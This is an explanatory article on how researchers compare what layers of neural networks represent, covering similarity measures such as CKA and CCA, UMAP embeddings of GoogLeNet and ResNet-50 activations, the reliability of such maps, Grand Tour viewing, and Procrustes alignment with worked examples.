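# Comparing what neural-network layers and architectures represent: aligned embeddings and layer similarity measures

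## Layers, activations and the problem of comparing them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through a series of steps called layers. Training sets the numbers inside each layer, and nobody decides beforehand what the middle layers will compute. Comparing those middle layers, within one network or across two, has become a small field of machine learning. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists among its uses studying how networks learn, how extra depth and width affect them, and how a model changes after an update. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) examines whether two networks of the same design, started from different random weights, end up with similar layers, and whether the layers of different designs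 correspond at all. Researchers usually feed both networks the same inputs and check whether their layers group those inputs in the same way.

### From a layer to a table of numbers

A layer turns one list of numbers into another. Each position in the output list is a neuron, and the number at that position for a given input is the neuron's activation. In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small filter slides over the picture, or over the previous layer's output, and produces one number at each position, so each filter corresponds to a grid of neurons.

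A full description of a neuron would list its output for every possible input. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SVCCA* that such a list is impossible to obtain and would be hard to learn anything from, so they used the neuron's responses to a finite set of inputs. Recording these responses for every neuron in a layer gives the activation matrix X. It has n rows, each containing the whole layer's response to one input, and p columns, each containing one neuron's responses to all the inputs. The number of neurons, p, is the layer's width. Each row is a point in p-dimensional space, so the layer can be pictured as a cloud of n points.

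The n inputs make up the probe set. A comparison must use the same probe set for every layer and model, so that row 17, for example, always corresponds to the same photograph. The probe set does not have to be the training data. In *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, Li and Scheidegger (2021) built an interactive viewer for such comparisons. They probed their networks with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled categories, and also used a set of face photographs from outside the training data.

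### GoogLeNet and ResNet-50

The two architectures that Li and Scheidegger set side by side are GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, both image classifiers.

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet, a network built mainly from nine "Inception" blocks. Each block applies 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters to the same input in parallel, along with a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and stacks the outputs together. Two small extra classifiers, used only during training, branch off from the third and sixth blocks and classify the image from the activations there. Their errors are added to the total with a weight of 0.3, which pushes the middle layers to separate the categories early.

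He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced ResNet-50 in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They had noticed that stacking more layers made networks worse, even on their own training data, and addressed this with skip connections. A block with a skip connection computes a function F of its input x and outputs F(x) + x. ResNet-50 has sixteen of these blocks, each a "bottleneck" of three convolutions: a 1×1 that reduces the number of channels, a 3×3, and a 1×1 that increases it again. When F(x) is small, a block's output is close to its input. In smaller residual networks, He and colleagues found that F(x) tended to be small compared with the responses of layers without skip connections. Some similarity between neighbouring layers of a ResNet therefore comes from the architecture itself.

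| | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with weights | 22 | 50 |
| Parameters | 7.0 million | 25.6 million |
| ImageNet top-1 accuracy | 66.3% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet top-5 error, ten crops | 9.15% | 6.71% |
| Neurons in a late block | 7 × 7 × 832 = 40,768 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 |

The parameter counts and top-1 accuracies for both networks come from *The challenge of representation learning* (Günther, Marelli and Petilli, 2023). Top-1 accuracy counts only the network's first guess. The top-5 errors, from He and colleagues, count a miss only when the right label is absent from the five best guesses, and they average over ten cut-outs of each image. With ten cut-outs, ResNet-50 reached about 77% top-1, so a gap of two or three points between sources probably reflects the test procedure more than the network. All of these figures are historical. GoogLeNet won the ImageNet classification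 contest in 2014 and deeper residual networks won it in 2015, but by 2017 a successor in the same list had reached 79.6%.

### Why the columns do not match

Comparing two activation matrices column by column fails even for networks of identical design, because neurons have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. The role each neuron learns depends on the random starting weights. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), a study of how networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, describes this lack of natural correspondence as a key challenge in analysing hidden layers. Layer widths also differ between architectures. Pairing the neurons in the table's two late blocks one to one would leave nearly 60,000 of ResNet-50's neurons unmatched.

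Even if we could sort the neurons and trim the layers to the same width, comparing them would still be difficult, as an example with just three inputs and two neurons shows.

| Input | Layer A, neuron 1 | Layer A, neuron 2 | Layer B, neuron 1 | Layer B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Wolf | 0 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| Truck | 15 | 15 | 21 | 3 |

Layer A seems to have a truck detector: its first neuron is inactive for the dog and wolf and active for the truck. Neither neuron in layer B follows this pattern, and the second neurons of the two layers are practically uncorrelated (about −0.06). But if we plot each input as a point, with the two activations as its coordinates, the points form the same triangle in both layers. Dog and wolf are 5 units apart, wolf and truck 15, and dog and truck about 15.8. Rotating layer A's plot clockwise by about 37 degrees gives layer B's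 exactly, so the layers differ only in how the neurons' axes are oriented relative to the inputs.

Real layers seem to spread what they encode across neurons in this way. Raghu and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and looked for the directions in activation space, each a weighted mix of many neurons, that the two networks shared most strongly. In a layer of 512 neurons, the first 25 shared directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. When they kept only the 100 neurons that contributed most to the top 20 directions, accuracy was lower than with those 20 directions alone. Comparing layers one neuron at a time would miss much of what is spread across neurons.

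### What a comparison may ignore

A sensible comparison should therefore overlook some differences between activation matrices. An invariance of a measure is a change to a representation that leaves the score as it was. Klabunde and colleagues list six families of change that the literature considers:

| Change | Effect on X | Distances between inputs | Angles between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation: reorder the neurons | XP, with P a permutation matrix | kept | kept |
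| Orthogonal transformation: rotate or reflect | XQ, with QᵀQ = I | kept | kept |
| Uniform (isotropic) scaling | aX, with a > 0 | all multiplied by a | kept |
| Shift (translation) | the same vector b added to every row | kept | not kept |
| Invertible linear map | XA, with A invertible | not kept | not kept |
| Affine map | XA, then a shift | not kept | not kept |

The angles here are measured between rows from the origin, so a shift changes them. The families of transformations are nested, since every permutation is an orthogonal transformation, every orthogonal transformation and every uniform scaling is an invertible linear map, and affine maps include all the other families. A measure that ignores a larger family tolerates more incidental differences between representations, but it can also miss more differences that matter.

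Most similarity measures give the same result when a layer's neurons are reordered, and few people dispute that they should. Rotation can matter more. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which each axis has a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", and a rotation would destroy that meaning. The main disagreement has been over whether measures should also be unaffected by invertible linear maps, which can stretch a layer's activations along one direction and squeeze them along another.

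Raghu and colleagues wanted a comparison that doesn't depend on the axes used to describe a layer. They reasoned that different networks have no natural alignment and that a layer is best thought of as the whole space its neurons span. They based their method on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of neurons in two layers that correlate most. Kornblith and colleagues describe another argument for this approach. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activations X by weights W. If X becomes XA and W becomes A⁻¹W, for some invertible matrix A, the product is still XW. The rest of the network is unaffected, which suggests that a comparison should treat X and XA as equivalent.

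Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should not ignore invertible linear maps. One of their objections rests on a theorem. Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers of equal width with at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and let both have full rank, meaning that no input's row is a linear combination of the others. Then some invertible A turns X into Y. A measure s that ignores such maps must give s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z) for any third layer Z, so X and Y get the same score against Z whatever they contain. The toy example has the same problem if the measure also ignores shifts, because a linear map plus a shift can turn any triangle into any other. The problem also affects the late block of ResNet-50, which has 100,352 neurons against 50,000 validation images. Adding images or shrinking the layer could avoid it, but Kornblith and colleagues thought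 it unnatural for a measure to need more examples than the network had for training.

Their deeper objection is that applying a linear map to the activations can change the result of training on them. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights, first fits the directions along which its inputs vary most (this is exact for linear models, and similar results hold for very wide networks). If training stops early, or the network has more parameters than it needs, the solution depends on how much the inputs originally varied along each direction. Rotations don't cause this problem, because with the usual random starting weights, training on rotated activations follows the same distribution of paths. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks started from different random weights have similar largest directions of variation, so roughly the same inputs lie close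 together in each network.

In the toy example, dividing layer A's first neuron by 15, an invertible linear map, moves the truck to (1, 15). The wolf is now 1 unit from the truck and still 5 from the dog. A measure that ignores invertible linear maps nevertheless treats this layer and the original as the same.

Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures in practice by training ten convolutional networks with ten layers each on CIFAR-10, identical except for their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer of another and counted how often the two were at the same depth. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the measure they preferred, compares the tables of pairwise similarities between inputs. Rotating or uniformly scaling the activations does not change CKA, but other linear maps can. CKA matched layers at the same depth 99.3%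 of the time, while the CCA-based measures did so between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

That lopsided result comes from one kind of network. On transformers, the architecture behind current language models, every measure passed the same test, and a CCA variant was among the slightly better ones. The test also depends on the assumption that layers at equal depth ought to match. The two camps are also closer than their argument suggests. Because CCA alone cannot distinguish a useful direction from noise, Raghu and colleagues first removed the directions of least variation from the activations, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. With that step, some linear maps can change their method's similarity score.

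In practice, researchers have largely followed Kornblith. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) calls CKA particularly simple and widely used, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) still counts it among the most widely used measures. Its popularity does little to show that it is the right measure, and Kornblith and colleagues called the problem "ill-defined" because it is unclear which aspects of a layer a measure should capture. Ignoring linear maps is defensible if the question is what a later layer could in principle extract. If the question is which inputs a layer places together, distances matter, and a measure can ignore little more than rotation, reflection, shift and uniform scaling.

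### How similar, and on which inputs

All of this concerns representational similarity, the likeness of activations inside two networks, as distinct from functional similarity, the likeness of their outputs. Outputs are much easier to compare because their columns have fixed meanings, so column 3 is the same category in both models. A measure that ignored permutations of these columns would wrongly treat a model certain that every picture shows a dog as equivalent to one certain that every picture shows a truck.

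Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 do behave differently, since their top-1 accuracies imply that ResNet-50 is right and GoogLeNet wrong on at least 8 in every 100 validation images. But different representations do not imply different behaviour, because two models can give the same answers through quite different layers. A high representational similarity score does not guarantee similar behaviour either. One way to check is model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another.

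Someone studying representational similarity might want to know how similar two layers are overall, or on which inputs they differ. A layer similarity measure takes the two layers' activation matrices for the same inputs and returns a single number for their overall similarity. That number can't identify the inputs on which the layers differ. If a third layer put the wolf next to the truck, its score against layer A would drop under a measure that takes distances into account, but the score wouldn't show which input caused the drop.

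The similarity score also depends on the probe set. Li and Scheidegger computed CKA between the layers of GoogLeNet using images from one ImageNet category at a time, and the pattern of scores varied by category. They concluded that a comparison needs a picture that shows every input as a point, placed so that readers can find the same input in both layers.

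## Turning a layer's activations into a map of inputs

Drawing a layer as one point per input requires reducing each input's many activations to a few coordinates. ResNet-50's late block produces about five billion activations for the 50,000 validation images, and earlier layers can produce even more. Li and Scheidegger first average neighbouring activations in the convolutional layers, then use UMAP, a non-linear method that keeps near neighbours near, to give each image 15 coordinates. They map each layer separately, and their viewer displays each map with the Grand Tour, an animation that keeps rotating the points and shows each rotation as a flat scatter plot.

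### Averaging before mapping

A convolutional layer's grids of activations can contain hundreds of thousands of values per image, and UMAP would take too long on a table with that many columns. Average pooling divides each grid into small squares and replaces each square with its mean. For example, a layer with 256 filters on a 56 × 56 grid has 802,816 values per image. Averaging over 4 × 4 squares leaves a 14 × 14 grid for each filter, or 50,176 values in total. Li and Scheidegger pool their layers down to a few tens of thousands of values, about as many as GoogLeNet's late block already has (40,768).

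Pooling keeps every filter but loses detail about where in the image each one responded. Two photographs of the same dog that differ by a shift of a few pixels therefore end up closer together than they were in the full activations. This matters little when studying which kinds of images a layer groups together, but it would make a layer that mainly encodes position seem to represent less than it does.

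### How UMAP places the points

*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) derives its method from topology, but in practice the method builds a network of neighbours and draws it. It first links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1. It then arranges the points in fewer dimensions so that strongly linked points lie close together.

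For each image i, UMAP finds the k images with the most similar activations, usually by ordinary straight-line distance. The user chooses k. A small k brings out fine detail, and a large k brings out broad structure at the expense of detail. The weight of the link from i to a neighbour j is

w(i → j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where d(i, j) is the distance between them and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, which therefore always gets a weight of 1. The local scale σᵢ controls how fast the weights fall off. UMAP sets it separately for each image, so that the k weights add up to log₂ k.

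Suppose k is 4, so the weights must add up to 2, and an image's neighbours lie at distances 5, 6, 7 and 9. Then σ is about 1.78 and the weights are 1, 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11. An image in a much emptier region, with neighbours at 50, 60, 70 and 90, has a σ ten times as large and exactly the same weights. McInnes and colleagues intended this, because they assume that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface and let the unit of distance vary from place to place to make that assumption hold. As a result, the weights don't record how crowded a region is.

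Because each image has its own scale, the link from i to j usually has a different weight than the link from j to i. UMAP merges the two weights, a and b, into a + b − ab, which is the probability that at least one of two independent events with probabilities a and b happens. For example, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.9. If neither image is among the other's k nearest neighbors, the merged weight is 0, no matter how far apart they are.

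In the map, a single formula gives the weight v of any pair of points at distance d:

v = 1 / (1 + α d^(2β))

UMAP fits the constants α and β so that v stays near 1 up to a minimum distance set by the user and decays roughly exponentially beyond it. The minimum distance determines how tightly points can pack, and McInnes and colleagues call it "essentially aesthetic".

UMAP then looks for positions at which the map's weights match the original ones. It measures the mismatch by cross-entropy, which for a pair with original weight w and map weight v is, leaving out a part that the map cannot change,

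−w log v − (1 − w) log(1 − v)

The total loss is the sum over all pairs. Pulling linked points together reduces the first term, and pushing unlinked points apart reduces the second. For a pair with w = 0.9, the loss is about 2.08 if the map puts the points far apart (v = 0.1) and 0.33 if v is also 0.9. For an unlinked pair, moving from v = 0.1 to v = 0.01 reduces the loss by less than 0.1, and moving the points even further apart reduces it by at most another 0.01. So once two unlinked groups are well apart, the loss hardly depends on the distance between them.

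Processing every pair of points would be slow, so UMAP samples them. It starts from a rough layout, computed from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the network of links. It then repeatedly picks linked pairs, each with a probability equal to its weight. It moves the two points in each pair closer together and pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen points. The moves shrink to zero by the end. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same activations give different maps.

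The older method t-SNE (2008) also works on neighbours. It turns the distances in the original space and in the map into two sets of probabilities and minimises the divergence between them. The probabilities must add up to 1 over the whole dataset, and the usual way of speeding up that calculation needs far more computation as the map gains dimensions. On a small set of handwritten digits, McInnes and colleagues found that t-SNE's running time grew faster than exponentially with the number of map dimensions, while UMAP's hardly changed. UMAP is therefore the practical choice for a 15-dimensional map.

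### Why fifteen dimensions

Most UMAP plots have two dimensions because they have to fit on a page. Li and Scheidegger illustrate the problem with using too few dimensions with a Klein bottle, a closed surface like a tube that bends round and joins its own end from the inside. The surface fits in four dimensions, but in three it has to pass through itself. Earlier research suggested that small patches of natural photographs may be arranged in this way. When Li and Scheidegger used UMAP to map a Klein bottle into three dimensions, the repulsion between points near the crossing tore the surface apart. In four dimensions the surface stayed continuous. Any single three-dimensional view of the four-dimensional map still shows a crossing that does not exist in four dimensions, so it helps to keep the view moving.

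They also tested real activations by running UMAP with different numbers of dimensions and recording the final loss. For a late Inception layer of GoogLeNet, the loss dropped sharply between two and four dimensions, fell more slowly up to eight, and then levelled off. For the softmax layer, which turns the network's output into 1,000 category probabilities, the loss was still falling at 19 dimensions. This is probably because the softmax layer has a separate axis for each category, and the network confuses these categories in many different combinations, which are hard to place side by side in only a few dimensions.

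Neither curve points to 15 dimensions in particular. Li and Scheidegger chose that number from experience, as enough to preserve the structure they cared about while still letting a web browser animate 50,000 points smoothly. By their measurements, it is more than necessary for the Inception layer but too few for the softmax layer. The loss depends only on the neighbour weights, so a flat curve means that extra dimensions have stopped helping to match the neighbours. It doesn't show whether long distances are preserved.

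### The case for a linear projection

A year before they published UMAP Tour, Li and Scheidegger argued against nonlinear maps such as UMAP and t-SNE in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020). The paper recommended linear projections, in which each map coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of the activations. With a fixed linear projection, a point moves only if its own activations change, whereas in UMAP and t-SNE its position depends on all the other points too.

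Li, Zhao and Scheidegger trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and recorded its ten-neuron softmax layer after every epoch (pass through the training data). The network learned most digits early, but it could not recognise 1 until epoch 14 or 7 until epoch 21. The main change in the layer's activations between epochs 13 and 14 was therefore that the 1s moved, but this was hard to spot in the UMAP and t-SNE maps because all the points moved dramatically. The network began to settle at epoch 30, yet the maps kept changing considerably from one epoch to the next, up to epoch 99. They called the missing property "data-visual correspondence", meaning that the size of a change in the picture should reflect the size of the change in the data.

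The second example concerned a network that confused sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. A hand-chosen linear projection placed the three kinds of shoe at the corners of a triangle. The network confused two categories for images along an edge, and all three for images in the middle. t-SNE wrongly separated the three categories. UMAP isolated the shoes from the other clothes, but its map did not distinguish three-way confusion from several two-way confusions.

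Both examples used a layer with only ten neurons, so a linear projection discards little. In 2021 Li and Scheidegger returned to their earlier argument that linear methods do not scale. The standard linear method, principal component analysis (PCA), picks the directions along which the data vary most. A large layer may need many directions to capture most of its variation, but graphics hardware limits how many dimensions a browser can rotate at 60 frames a second. PCA drops any directions beyond that limit, while UMAP can use the available dimensions more flexibly.

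This is a fair practical argument, but it doesn't answer the earlier objection. UMAP Tour fits each layer separately, so some of the movement between two maps comes from the fitting. Rotating one map to match the other removes only differences in orientation. Methods that fit several maps jointly, such as Dynamic t-SNE and AlignedUMAP, can reduce the movement caused by fitting, although Li, Zhao and Scheidegger thought Dynamic t-SNE still had other problems of interpretation. They also conceded that non-linear methods are often better for finding clusters. UMAP Tour follows their suggestion to use a non-linear method to reach a moderate number of dimensions and the Grand Tour to display the result.

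### Distances, sizes and neighbours

UMAP gives dense and sparse regions the same weights, so the size of a cluster on the map should be a poor guide to its spread in the data. *ScaleMAP* (2026) confirms this with artificial data. UMAP drew three clouds at the same size when they had equal numbers of points but increasing spread. It drew three X-shaped groups at different sizes when they had equal extent but increasing numbers of points. UMAP also shortened a thin bridge of points between two clusters so much that a reader could miss it. On a map of a layer, a cluster of dogs may be large only because the probe set contains many dog photographs.

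Biologists use the same methods to map cells by gene activity, and they have tested more thoroughly than anyone how well the maps preserve distances. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on a two-dimensional map. They used the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The average was consistently above 0.7; at 0.7, two sets of 30 share about 14 members. The maps also did poorly at preserving which cell types were most alike, with a correlation of at most 0.4 with the original ranking. On the UMAP map, some small groups whose members were close together in the original data looked as scattered as groups whose members were far apart.

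Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of how well a map preserves distances between and within cell types, the elephant-shaped map scored about as well as UMAP and t-SNE. They concluded that such maps do more harm than good in exploratory work.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores but rejected the conclusion, because both measures concern distances. They also checked how often a cell's neighbours on the map were of the same type. It was more than 90% of the time in UMAP and t-SNE, but less than 62% in the elephant and in a two-dimensional PCA map. Every method kept less than 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, with UMAP and t-SNE keeping more than 15% and the other two maps less than 5%. The cell types came from clustering, which might have favoured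 maps that show clusters, but simulated data with known types led to the same conclusion.

The two sides disagree more about what a map is for than about the numbers. Both accept that maps distort distances and should not be used for further measurements. Lause and colleagues make a good case that a map can still suggest which groups exist, because a point's neighbours on the map usually come from the right region of the original data, even when they are not its nearest neighbours there. They want researchers to check any such finding in the original data, and *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) gives the same advice.

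These tests used cells and two-dimensional maps, so the percentages do not carry over to Li and Scheidegger's 15-dimensional maps of images. Extra dimensions should help preserve neighbours, as the falling loss suggests, but they help less with distances. Chari and Pachter calculate that keeping all the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That figure comes from a general guarantee, and data with a simple structure may need far fewer, but 15 is a long way short of it. The viewer also sees only two dimensions of the layout at a time.

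Even the clusters on a map can mislead. *dtour* (2026) describes a map of 276,000 cells from developing mouse brains, on which UMAP split one type of cell into two distant clusters. An animated tour of the first eight principal components showed that type as a single group throughout. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that a reader cannot always infer from a t-SNE map how strongly the data cluster or how extreme an outlier is. It also cites a 2026 theorem that any method with a fixed number of map dimensions, whether two or 15, misrepresents the neighbourhoods of almost all possible datasets. A trained layer's activations are hardly a typical dataset, though, so a map may misrepresent them less.

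Running UMAP again helps to expose some of these errors. McInnes and colleagues mapped samples of a million-cell dataset and compared them with the map of the whole, after shifting, scaling and rotating each to fit. UMAP's maps were considerably more consistent than t-SNE's, and its map of a 5% sample was closer to the full map than t-SNE's was at any sample size. However, consistency is only weak evidence that a map is accurate. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the maps are extremely stable even though they show patterns in noise. McInnes and colleagues had warned that UMAP can find such patterns, much as people see constellations among the stars. Points spread at random through a cube formed spurious structure when k was small.

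### Does UMAP preserve global structure?

Li and Scheidegger write that UMAP "can reliably preserve the global structure" of high-dimensional data, citing the original UMAP paper. But in that paper, McInnes and colleagues say only that UMAP "arguably" preserves more global structure than t-SNE. Their evidence is mostly visual. For example, UMAP separated footwear from other clothes more clearly on a map of clothing images. In their section on weaknesses, they add that UMAP "may not be the best choice" when global structure is the main interest.

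*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 papers that used maps made with methods such as t-SNE and UMAP. It found that researchers often cite a method's original paper to show that the method preserves global structure, which later evidence does not always support. Of the four main methods in the review, UMAP had the highest ratio of misuse to use. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

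Work from 2026 mostly goes against the strong claim. *Stochastic non-metric MDS for noisy high-dimensional data* (2026) compares UMAP and t-SNE with multidimensional scaling, which arranges points to match the original distances or, in its non-metric form, the order of those distances. UMAP and t-SNE were far better at preserving neighbours on all five datasets but very poor at preserving global structure. Non-metric scaling had or tied for the best global score in 14 of 15 comparisons.

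*Quantifying Local and Global Fidelity of Nonlinear Embeddings* (2026) reports mixed results on twelve large datasets. On seven, its test classed t-SNE and UMAP as local methods and PCA as a global one. On the other five, t-SNE was still better locally, but PCA had no clear global advantage, and t-SNE was slightly ahead globally on one of them. A two-dimensional PCA map is therefore not always a safer guide to the overall layout than a t-SNE map. Where PCA did win globally, it overtook t-SNE only once neighbourhoods reached about 9% to 20% of the data. For 50,000 ImageNet validation images, that would be 4,500 to 10,000 images, the equivalent of 90 to 200 whole categories. If layer activations behave like those datasets, a broad grouping such as "dogs" could still be small enough for a neighbour map such as t-SNE to do well.

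Li and Scheidegger have some indirect evidence that UMAP preserves global structure. In four small networks, similarity scores computed from the 15-dimensional maps closely followed CKA scores computed from the full activations, which would be surprising if UMAP had completely scrambled the large-scale arrangement. But a whole layer's score can still match CKA when particular clusters are in the wrong places. Some of the arrangement may also come from UMAP's starting layout. Jeon and colleagues cite Kobak and Linderman (2021), who found that the starting positions strongly affect how faithful the final map is. UMAP can retain some global structure, and probably more in 15 dimensions than in two, but it is too strong to say that it does so reliably.

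### Which readings are safe

Jeon and colleagues match methods to tasks by what each method preserves. They consider UMAP and t-SNE suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, and recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling for comparing distances, densities or the separation between classes. The following rough guide to mapping a layer combines their advice with the other findings.

| What a reader sees | How far to trust it |
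|---|---|
| Many images of one kind form a group | Usually a real similarity in the activations, though any single pair of neighbours may be wrong |
| One image lies outside every group | A good reason to inspect it, but its distance from the rest means little |
| One group is larger or denser than another | Not evidence that its activations vary more or less |
| Two groups are close together or far apart | A hypothesis to check against the activations |
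| A wide gap separates two categories | Possibly exaggerated |
| One kind of image forms two groups | Worth checking with new runs, other values of k and a linear projection |
| A trail of points connects two groups | Possibly an artefact; *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists false trajectories among the known faults |
| A group moves between two maps | Convincing only if it moves more than it does between repeated runs on the same layer |

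A pattern in the map is fairly easy to check, because every point corresponds to a row of the activation matrix. If GoogLeNet's map shows dogs near wolves and far from trucks, a researcher can select those rows and compute the average distances between the groups directly, before or after pooling. Repeated runs need more care. Eight of the twelve practitioners Jeon and colleagues interviewed had tuned the settings by hand, typically to get a clear or attractive map with well-separated clusters. Fixing the settings in advance, or showing the maps for several values of k, makes it harder to pick a map because it supports a favoured reading.

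## Aligning and viewing the maps of two layers

UMAP gives every image 15 coordinates in each layer, but a screen has only two dimensions, so Li and Scheidegger view each map with the Grand Tour. Separately fitted maps can also face different ways, with the dogs at the top of one and at the bottom of the other. Li and Scheidegger line up two maps with orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that brings one map closest to the other.

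### The Grand Tour

According to Asimov and Buja (1994), one inspiration for the Grand Tour was walking around an abstract sculpture in a museum to make sense of it. *The Grand Tour* (Asimov, 1983) presents a many-dimensional cloud of points as a sequence of two-dimensional views. The sequence must eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible two-dimensional view. For human viewers, each view should also differ only slightly from the one before, and the path should be as straight as possible so that it keeps reaching new views.

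In UMAP Tour, each frame takes one matrix multiplication. If xᵢ is the row of coordinates for image i, its screen position at time t is

first two entries of xᵢGₜ

where Gₜ is a 15 × 15 rotation matrix that changes smoothly over time. The rotation preserves every distance between points, but dropping the other 13 coordinates does not. Two images that are far apart on the screen are at least that far apart in the map, while two that coincide on the screen may be far apart in a direction the frame leaves out. As the view turns, such pairs separate. Images that are close in all 15 dimensions stay close in every frame.

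Asimov's "torus method" builds Gₜ from simple turns, each of which rotates only one pair of coordinates. Fifteen coordinates form 105 pairs, so there are 105 angles. Each angle grows at its own constant speed, and choosing speeds such as the square roots of 2, 3 and 5 prevents the combination from repeating. Asimov also proved that a shorter list of 27 turns is enough to reach every flat view.

But reaching them all takes a very long time. Asimov calculated a lower bound on the number of views needed for every possible view to lie within a given angle of one of them. For an angle of 30 degrees, the bound is 43 views in four dimensions, about 200 million in 14 and about 3 billion in 16. At 60 frames a second, 200 million frames would last more than a month, and a smooth tour needs many more because its neighbouring frames are nearly the same. A viewer of a 15-dimensional map therefore sees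 only a tiny fraction of its views. A large, well-separated group will probably show up anyway, but a pattern visible only from a narrow range of angles is easy to miss.

Lee, Cook and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Review of the State-of-the-Art on Tours for Dynamic Visualization* that flat views also become harder to read as the number of dimensions grows, because most of them show the points piled up near the centre in a roughly bell-shaped cloud. Some tours correct for this by spreading out the centre, and others highlight only the points close to the viewing plane, which can reveal hollow shapes or small structures.

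Lee and colleagues also compare a tour with t-SNE on ten-dimensional data. t-SNE showed six clearly separated clusters, but a tour of the original data showed that three of them were tiny and very close together. UMAP Tour cannot correct this kind of error because it rotates coordinates that UMAP has already distorted.

Waiting for a useful view is slow, so UMAP Tour lets the user steer by dragging a group of points across the screen. Many older tools instead provide a handle for each coordinate. Moving the handle for coordinate j changes the first two entries in row j of Gₜ, which give the direction in which that coordinate points on the screen. This works well when the coordinates have meaning, as in a softmax layer, where each one corresponds to a category. UMAP's coordinates have no such meaning, so handles for them would be little help.

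When the user drags points, the viewer computes a new rotation that moves them towards the cursor, and all the other points turn with them. The user can therefore quickly look for a view that separates the dogs from the wolves by trying to drag them apart. However, there are a huge number of possible views, and a small group may stand out in one of them by chance. Measuring the group's distance from the other points in all 15 dimensions is a useful check.

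### Finding the best rotation

UMAP's loss depends only on the distances between points in the map, so turning or mirroring a finished map leaves the loss unchanged. Its orientation carries no information about the layer. Let X and Y be the maps of two layers, with the same image in the same row of each, and shift both so that their average point lies at the origin. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix Q that minimises

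‖XQ − Y‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a matrix. The quantity to minimise is therefore the sum, over all images, of the squared distance between an image's position in the turned map and its position in the other map. Expanding it gives

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY)

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Turning X does not change its size, so only the last term depends on Q, and the task is to make that trace as large as possible.

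The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection. Applied to XᵀY, it gives UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, with entries σ₁, σ₂ and so on that are never negative. Matrices inside a trace can move from one end of the product to the other, so

tr(QᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(VᵀQᵀUΣ) = z₁₁σ₁ + z₂₂σ₂ + …

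where the z's are the diagonal entries of Z = VᵀQᵀU. Because Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which makes Z the identity matrix. Solving VᵀQᵀU = I for Q gives

Q = UVᵀ

Four points in two dimensions are enough to try this out. Y is X turned anticlockwise by 90 degrees.

| Point | X | Y | Halfway between X and Y |
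|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| B | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| C | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −0.5) |
| D | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−0.5, −1.5) |

Here XᵀY = [[0, 16], [−4, 0]]. In its decomposition, U is the identity matrix, Σ has 16 and 4 on its diagonal, and Vᵀ is [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]. So Q = UVᵀ = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]. This sends (2, 1) to (−1, 2) and recovers Y exactly, so the squared mismatch falls from 40 to 0.

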